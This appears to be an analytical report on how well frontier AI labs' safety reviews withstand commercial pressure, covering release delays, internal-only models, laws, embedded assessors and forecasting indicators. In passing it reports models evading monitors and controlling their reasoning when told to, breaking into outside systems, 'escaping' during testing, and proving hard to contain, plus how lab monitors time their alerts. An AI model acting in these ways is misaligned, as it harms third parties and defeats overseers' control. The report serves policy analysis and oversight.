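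That tally depends heavily on which cases are included. Without NASA and the 737 MAX, which have no comparison group, standards fell in five of six cases. Without credit ratings and drug reviews as well, where other researchers dispute the findings, they fell in three of four. One of those three is airlines, which count if the test is whether less profitable airlines had more accidents, but not if it is whether accidents rose after deregulation. On the second test the tally is two of four, and both cases, New York and Gujarat, involve paid checkers. Governments exposed producers to price competition in two of the industries, airlines and nuclear power. Neither shows a general fall in safety, and both kept strong safety regulators.

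Adding cases is just as easy. Including the Swedish vehicle inspections and the reactor licences changes the original seven of eight to nine of ten. Reasonable choices about which cases to include therefore produce figures from 50% to 90%, and that range is too wide for a forecast to use any one figure as a base rate without adjustment.

The tally also treats small and large effects alike. One more rival made a New York inspection station only slightly more lenient, while auditors in Gujarat often reported false readings. A large, lasting fall in standards by a particular date is therefore probably less common than the tally suggests. Credit ratings took about a decade to lose accuracy, and the first 737 MAX crash came seven years after the plane's launch. The quickest changes followed direct changes to incentives, such as the FDA's deadlines and the new pay rules for Gujarat's auditors.

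## Models delayed or restricted after review

A lab can test every model thoroughly and still release each one on the planned date. The best evidence that its reviews influence its decisions would be a case in which a review led the lab to give up something it wanted, such as sales of a product it held back.

Labs delay models for many reasons, so a delay counts here only if it meets three conditions:

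- The model was otherwise ready for customers. A lab gives up little by holding back a model it hasn't finished.
- A rival had a comparable product or was about to have one. A lab with a clear lead can wait without losing many customers.
- No other cause explains the delay, such as a shortage of computing power or a government order.

The table applies this test to the main candidates since mid-2025.

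| Case | Otherwise ready? | Comparable rival? | Other cause? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Yes | Not yet | Possibly a compute shortage | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes, already released | Nearly | Government order | No |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Nearly | Yes | Government request | No |
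| Gemini 3.5 Pro, summer 2026 | No | Yes | Weak coding results | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Probably | Yes | Partly a security incident | Yes, narrowly |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No, training hadn't begun | Unknown | None known | No |

### Astra

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

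Later tests showed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Experts tested it against a hardened browser, and it combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI announced the finding on September 1 and released Astra two days later.

By then OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more often. In one test, it refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it was restricting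 a product it was keen to sell.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, argued on August 14 that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It launched Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released Astra. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as having fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases.

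The launch came 27 days after OpenAI announced its first finding, but the review explains only part of the delay. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had paused its latest models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. A spokesperson told reporters that this pause had delayed Astra, and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. Only the extra time is good evidence that review can delay a launch. If that extra time was two weeks, the review cost OpenAI about $96 million in sales, at the illustrative rate of $48 million a week used earlier.

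OpenAI delayed other work for longer, holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work.

Waiting also had benefits for OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. It would also have been hard to defend rushing out a model that was even better at hacking, weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into another company. Astra therefore shows that a review can delay a flagship model when a public failure has just made the danger obvious, but it is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do without a recent failure.

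OpenAI launched Astra despite another worrying result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously and would keep investigating. Its framework sets a Critical threshold for hacking but none for how easily staff can monitor a model, which may be why only the hacking result led to a delay. OpenAI also had some reassuring evidence, since Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

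### The open-weight model of 2025

OpenAI first postponed its open-weight model in June 2025. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing". That delay was for research, so it doesn't count as a delay after review. On July 11, a week before the planned launch, Altman postponed the model again to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that a model's weights can't be recalled after release. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5, about three weeks late.

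The model was ready enough for OpenAI to have scheduled its release, and Moonshot, a Chinese lab already competing for the same users, released its open-weight Kimi K2 that same week, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. There is no public evidence that OpenAI cited safety to gain time for a model that suddenly looked weak beside a competitor's, though a lab in that position might do so. OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, called the model "phenomenal", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

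The case qualifies, but the delay hurt OpenAI less than Astra's did. The model was free to download, so OpenAI lost attention and goodwill rather than sales. Altman also didn't say that any test had gone badly. The delay shows that OpenAI would postpone a launch to allow time for testing, which is evidence about how thorough its review is as well as how much review can affect a release.

### Mythos

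Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case, and it involved a more serious finding than the open-weight delay. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. This was the first time the company had published a system card for a model without making it generally available. According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The company's later delay in training also went beyond what its own rules required.

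Anthropic's staff had used an early version of Mythos widely since February 24, so the model was ready in that sense. But two of the conditions are in doubt. OpenAI did not preview a model it considered comparable at hacking until June 26, so Anthropic could hold Mythos back for months without losing many customers to a comparable one. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted Mythos. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported this suspicion, along with Anthropic's reply that safety was its only motive. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the following quarter, which makes the suspicion plausible, but it could have had both too few chips and a real safety concern.

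On June 9, less than three months after announcing the restriction, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable automatically passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dianne Penn, who called the launch "deliberately more conservative" and expected the filters to catch fewer harmless requests over time. Anthropic said it released the model then because it was confident in these guardrails. But the release also came 17 days before OpenAI's preview and in the month Anthropic first filed to go public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic chose the date because the safeguards were ready or because of competition and its plans to go public.

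Fable also reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by continuing to restrict Mythos. Anthropic could sell most customers the same underlying model at twice the price of its Opus models, and it lost mainly the sales that depended on the blocked uses.

### Delays with other causes

The US government caused two of the interruptions in 2026. Days after the June launch, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and customers got Fable back on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies at the administration's request, although it had found the model below the Critical threshold. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI had already planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. GPT-5.6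 went on general sale 13 days later, so the request may have added little delay.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines, Fortune (2026) reported. Outlook Business attributes the delay to coding performance and cites current and former employees who feared that Google would lose ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. The case fails the test, but it shows that a lab can accept a commercially painful delay when its managers care about the reason, which here was that the product wasn't good enough.

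Meta concluded in an April 2026 safety report that the remaining risks of its Muse Spark model were acceptable for release. It later planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. If Meta keeps the 1.3 weights private, it will be hard to attribute that to review, because the company also has commercial and legal reasons to do so. xAI is not publicly known to have delayed or restricted a model after review.

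Anthropic's delay of November 30 doesn't count as a delay after review because the model did not yet exist. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and kept its current models on sale, although Eadicicco described the delay as a pause in general releases. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, taking them off other work. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Investors didn't seem to mind, since the shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's share price is weak evidence,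 but it suggests that a lab may overestimate how badly the market will take a delay.

### Two cases in 21 launches

Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI launched at least 10 major models and Anthropic at least 11, counting models released together as one. Two of those 21 launches, gpt-oss and Astra, pass the test, or just under 10%. Google, Meta and xAI launched at least six more, which lowers the share to about 7%. Requiring a disclosed finding as well as a delay would leave only Astra, about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's launches. Accepting Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos restriction, and not requiring a comparable rival, would raise the count to three, or 14% of the two labs' launches.

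Most reviews found nothing that called for a delay, so these figures don't measure how likely a lab is to act on a bad result. A more useful rate would count only reviews that found a serious new danger. In the two clearest public examples, Mythos Preview and Astra, the lab restricted access. But labs choose what to disclose, and they have more reason to publicise an alarming result when they have acted on it.

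The count of two is probably too low. Labs rarely announce launch dates far in advance, so a lab that finds a problem can usually postpone the release without outsiders noticing. The 2025 delay was visible only because Altman had already promised the model. Labs also have reason to keep delays quiet, because explaining one tells rivals about their schedule and may worry customers. According to Forlini, OpenAI shut down an unreleased model that had played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI had planned to sell it. The count could also be too high, since a lab can blame safety for a delay that has a more embarrassing cause.

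### Models that stay inside the lab

A lab can also respond to a bad review by keeping the model for internal use only. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24) that many employees of the two labs no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

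OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what share of staff agree with them. But neither company disputed the account of the models in the replies Axios quoted.

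Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it. But someone could still steal its weights, and the model could still act against instructions while staff test it or give it work, as in the Hugging Face attack. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was still developing had broken into an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A review completed just before release would have come too late to prevent either incident.

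An internal model can also affect the models that customers eventually get. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release "Model 2" but used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. If a model like this has an unnoticed flaw, it could pass the flaw on through the code it writes or the data it generates.

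Labs have started to review models before internal use, though much more briefly than before release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had done so for any model. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for internal use of a model like Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now runs alignment tests that can block such use, then restricts access for a period. OpenAI aims for its monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These steps could take an hour, in which a model that can attack computers without help could do a good deal of damage.

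A price war may make internal-only use more attractive. A lab can use a withheld model to write its software or improve the cheaper models it sells, so it gives up less revenue than it would by shelving the model. Suppose a lab fully reviews and releases four models in a year, and uses a fifth, more dangerous model only internally, without a comparable review. A forecaster who counts only released models would put the lab's rate of full review at 100%, but it falls to 80% if every model in regular use is counted.

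## Laws, agreements and outside assessors that hold review in place

Until August 2025, no law specifically required labs to review models before release, though a lab that skipped review might have broken a promise. The EU and California have since made parts of review compulsory, and OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside assessors work inside their companies. None of these measures covers a whole review, so a lab in a hurry could still skip much of the process without violating any of them.

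### SB 53 and similar state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must publish a report by launch day that summarises their catastrophic risk assessment, its results and the role of outside evaluators. Several of the 2025 safety reports that came out after launch would probably violate the law now.

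The law also applies to models that stay inside the lab. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

But the lab decides what its review contains. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it sets thresholds, uses outside evaluators and decides on a release, but a company can limit what it must comply with by committing to very little in that description. A lab can also loosen a rule before releasing a model. It has 30 days from the change to publish the new text and a justification, though xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision. The compute threshold leaves another gap, since a small, cheap model may fall below it.

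Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the law is designed this way because governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, and waiting until they know more could be dangerous. California therefore lets companies choose their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and has public bodies check it. The report calls the law a first step and says that California still has to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. Two of the people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Winshell (2025) is less sympathetic in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributing the law's limits to industry lobbying, which removed safety and liability provisions from the bill.

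Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a week's delay cost a lab $24 million in profit, so the largest fine for one violation equals the profit lost in about seven hours of delay. A lab is more likely to fear the investigation, which takes up executives' time and can make internal documents public.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Labs would have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have stopped a launch, but the final version dropped it. According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

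### Enforcement in California

The first alleged breach of SB 53 came within weeks. The law makes a lab's own framework binding, so the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was also an accusation that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, the ability on which its defence depended. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

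Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires only that a company choose a plan, be honest about it and keep to it. The dispute shows that even this can be hard to enforce. If a court can enforce a lab's framework, the lab's lawyers will want it to be vague, which would also make it easier to get around in launch week.

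California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone much further over the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

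Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies, and says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights a further charge, that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by withholding details of incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations.

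The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Both are much older and broader than SB 53, so a lab that complies with SB 53 may still have to defend its conduct in court. The suit is mainly about harm that OpenAI's models did while the company was developing and testing them, and it doesn't accuse OpenAI of skipping a review. If California wins, labs may have to run dangerous tests in more secure environments. That would make testing safer but slower, and labs are most tempted to drop slow tests.

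The attorney general's office has had limited technical expertise for such cases. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

California has more legal power over OpenAI than over its rivals. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Politico reporting summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Delaware's attorney general, who also had to clear the restructuring, said at the time that the committee could halt a release even if the model was within OpenAI's risk thresholds. Few other binding documents give anyone such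 direct power over a launch. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and nobody outside the company can make it use that power.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires more than California's law and carries larger penalties. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026, so any enforcement record is at most four months old. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

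For a lab with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. If breaking the rules let the lab launch two weeks earlier, it would gain about $48 million in profit on the same illustrative figures. Even a 4% chance of the full fine has an expected cost of $60 million, which is more than the gain. The Commission can therefore deter labs without fining them often, as long as they believe it might fine them.

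Most labs show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice. A lab that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, bring in qualified independent evaluators, and go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The code's figure for most evaluations is 20 business days (four weeks), which is twice as long as METR had with Opus 5.5 and more than six times as long as AISI had with Opus 4.6.

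Anthropic may have followed the code despite those short windows. The 20 days are guidance, not a strict minimum, and a lab can count work by its own staff or on earlier checkpoints. A lab can also skip outside evaluation under the code if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception would suit a lab with many cheap models to release. Because the reports go to the AI Office, the public often can't tell whether a lab relied on either exception.

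Labs can also avoid the code and, for a time, the Act. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, which left it bound by the Act but free to show compliance by other means. Because the Act applies to models on the European market, a lab racing a rival could launch in the United States first and in Europe a few weeks later.

### Government testing agreements

The British and American government institutes test models before release under agreements with the labs. In August 2024 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provide for access to major new models before and after launch. Labs face no publicly known penalty for withholding a model from testing, and neither institute can use these agreements to block a release.

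Labs don't seem to have to wait for the results either. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released six models while AISI was still restricting its testing after its own agents misbehaved. A lab could give an institute three days instead of eight, or a model that refuses dangerous requests, and still say that the government had tested it.

The US government has had more influence over releases by other means. In June it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and it used export controls against Fable 5. Both episodes show that a government can stop a release without a law on safety reviews. But they depended on what officials wanted at the time, and a different administration, or the same one a month later, might have preferred a faster launch.

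### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It runs to one page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of "controls and audits":

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
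- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Gan notes that it sets no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

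None of the four layers requires a lab to finish any test before launch. The outside auditor checks whether the lab's controls work, which it could do once a year without seeing an unreleased model. A lab could therefore stop all outside pre-release testing and still comply with the accord. The board committee may be the most useful part, because a chief executive will find it harder to ignore a bad finding that independent directors have also read. This only helps if the directors get the report before launch.

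The accord also doesn't specify who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define independence or set rules for handling conflicts of interest. One lab could hire a firm that helped design its controls and limit the review to a few narrow questions, while another paid for a thorough examination, and both would meet the same commitment. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but readers can check the claim against the accord's text.

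### Assessors inside the labs

Embedded assessors deepen review much more than the accord does. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November with four organisations: METR and Apollo Research, which had tested its models before, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. The terms below come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

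| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Each assessor publishes independently |
| What the lab can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

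An assessor who works on site at a lab can follow a model through training instead of relying on a ten-day window before each launch. The assessor can see which internal tests went badly and notice if staff drop a test. The assessor can't stop a release, but can report that managers ignored a warning, which gives the review some force.

Redactions and delays could take away much of that benefit. METR's October assessment of Anthropic lost most of its most informative evidence, in METR's view, to redactions, so readers may be unable to judge a criticism even when the lab permits it. OpenAI's launches in the second half of 2026 were often less than three weeks apart, so if an assessor agreed to wait 30 days before publishing a problem with one model, customers might be using the next one by the time they read about it.

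METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't tell its examiners to leave or refuse them records. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. No lab lets anyone else assign its assessors.

Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would make them much harder to remove. Such a law wouldn't solve the problem Krywko identifies in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, which is that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. An assessor with full access may still miss a danger if its tests are outdated.

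### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors also need employees who will tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely its staff can do so. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

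The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about confidential information while giving METR something it needed to know. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, outsiders would have to know what the three shared, whether anyone had authorised it, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conversations before. OpenAI made METR an embedded assessor about five weeks later, which suggests it didn't object to METR itself. But employees who know colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute involving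 METR may now check with a lawyer before answering METR's questions.

The timing of the dismissals also made OpenAI's claim to welcome dissent harder to believe. According to Basu, the New York Times had reported ten days earlier that executives disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

SB 53 bars labs from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so the law may not protect an employee who reports the same danger to one of them.

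### Bills in Congress and a waiting period

Congress has three main proposals for stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main effect on review | Main limit |
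|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Federal evaluations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval required before an advanced model is released | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Most measures start after 18 months |

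The MONITOR Act would strengthen review the most, because a lab would need someone else's permission to launch. The SAFE AI Act would take longer to matter, since most of it would not have taken effect until June 2028 even if Congress had passed it in December 2026. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an accountant's critique of the FRONTIER Act, welcomed the bill as it stood in August but argued that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as they work and the people who verify them are truly independent.

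Amodei has proposed a different kind of law, which would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is two to three times the four weeks in the code of practice, and about as long as the labs' recent intervals between flagships. The wait wouldn't apply to sales, so a lab could release the model to customers on the first day. A lab might also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, so that no model was "much stronger" than the last.

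Gan's model suggests why a lab would prefer a legal requirement to its own promise. At the model's assumed rate, a lab that waited 60 to 90 days alone would raise a rival's odds against it by about 16–25%. If every lab waited equally long, nobody's odds would change.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The charge has some merit. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would impose a new cost mainly on its rivals, and fixed costs weigh most on small companies. Desai, who favours stricter auditing, also warns against making it so expensive that smaller developers can't take part. But the waiting period would slow the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give the others time to catch up. Whether the law would protect Anthropic from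 competition therefore depends largely on where Congress set the thresholds. Sacks would have a strong case if every startup had to be audited, but if the rules covered only frontier companies, they would mainly burden the companies he accuses of writing them.

### Lawsuits, insurers and customers

Lawsuits give labs some reason to test, mostly for harms with identifiable victims. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices, accusing the company of ignoring safety warnings and releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it harmed users. Such suits could make a lab more careful about children's safety, but also about what it writes down, since a plaintiff could use an internal test that found a danger to help prove that the company knew.

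Insurers and business customers could demand proof of testing, and products that provide it are appearing. Desai describes one from AICPA, the accountants' body, and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a supplier's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. At the pace of launches in 2026, a lab could release about four models between one quarterly test and the next. The product's existence also doesn't show how many customers insist on it, or that any has refused to buy a model because its review was too short.

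### Which supports protect which part of review

The ratings below are judgements about how well each support in force would hold if a lab badly wanted to launch.

| Support | Existence | Depth | Force | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Strong | Medium | Medium, untested | EU amends the Act, or a lab leaves the code |
| SB 53 | Strong | Weak | Weak | Repeal or federal override |
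| OpenAI's agreement with California | Medium | Weak | Strong on paper, for one lab | Renegotiation with the state |
| Embedded assessors | Weak | Strong | Medium | The lab ends the access |
| Government testing agreements | Weak | Medium | Weak | Either side stops |
| White House accord | Weak | Weak | Weak | A signatory ignores it |

California's SB 53 does the most to ensure that review happens at all, ahead of the EU's rules, because anyone can check on launch day whether the lab has published its report. The EU's rules do more to protect the depth of review, since SB 53 sets no standard for the time or access reviewers get. Embedded assessors protect depth best, but a lab can withdraw their access much faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

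A review's power to stop a launch has the least reliable protection. OpenAI's committee can stop one, but its members are part of the company's own governance. The Commission is independent of the labs, but its power to withdraw a model is so new that it has had little time to have an effect. Assessors can embarrass a lab that ignores a finding, provided the lab doesn't redact it. If a chief executive at another American lab accepted a serious risk, disclosed it accurately and launched on time, SB 53 would probably give California no grounds to object, unless the lab's own framework had ruled out the launch.

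## Indicators forecasters can track

Labs do most of their reviewing in private, but they publish enough about prices, launches and policies for forecasters to notice some changes. Several readings below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which compares what nine AI companies had disclosed about their safety work by June 3, 2026.

The worrying values are judgements, because there are too few past cases to calibrate them. They mark changes that would be unusual if review were holding steady. For example, the EU code's 20 working days equal 28 calendar days, so a lab that releases flagship models less than 28 days apart couldn't review each one for that long without the reviews overlapping.

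| Indicator | Definition | Source and updates | Latest reading | Worrying value | How a lab could flatter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure: price | Yearly fall in the lowest price at which any public model reaches a set score | Epoch AI, irregular | 13-fold (September 2026) | Over 30-fold | Keep list prices up and discount privately |
| Pressure: gross margin | Revenue minus the cost of serving customers, as a share of revenue | Company accounts, quarterly for Anthropic | Nearest figure: Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell 17% to $1.72 (third quarter) | A second fall of over 15% in a row | Book serving costs as research |
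| Pressure: release interval | Median days between a lab's flagships over six months | Launch posts, every launch | Anthropic 76.5, OpenAI 56 (June–November 2026) | Under 28 | Call a launch a preview |
| Existence: card on time | Share of new models with a system card on release day | Labs' websites, every launch | No full count; one disputed case at Google (February 2026) | Any flagship without one, or under 90% overall | Publish a thin card |
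| Existence: outside evaluator | Share of launches before which an independent body, publicly named by the lab, tested the model | System cards and lab statements, every launch | 4 of 5 flagships (coded below) | Half or fewer of ten launches | Invite an evaluator that asks for little |
| Existence: borrowed reports | Share of cheaper models covered only by an earlier model's report | System cards, every launch | No public count | Over half in six months | Publish a one-page addendum |
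| Depth: testing window | Median working days an outside evaluator had with a near-final model | System cards and evaluators' reports, most big launches | 10 for METR with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Under 5 | Give longer access but cap its use |
| Depth: dropped tests | Kinds of test in a lab's last flagship card that the new one omits without a replacement | System cards, every flagship | At least 1 for Opus 4.7 | 2 in one card, or one slow test missing twice running | Keep the test's name and run an easier version |
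| Force: delays and restrictions | Share of major launches a lab delayed or restricted because of its review | Lab statements and press, irregular | 2 of 21 at OpenAI and Anthropic (July 2025–November 2026) | A serious new danger disclosed, with no delay, limit or added safeguard | Blame an ordinary delay on safety |
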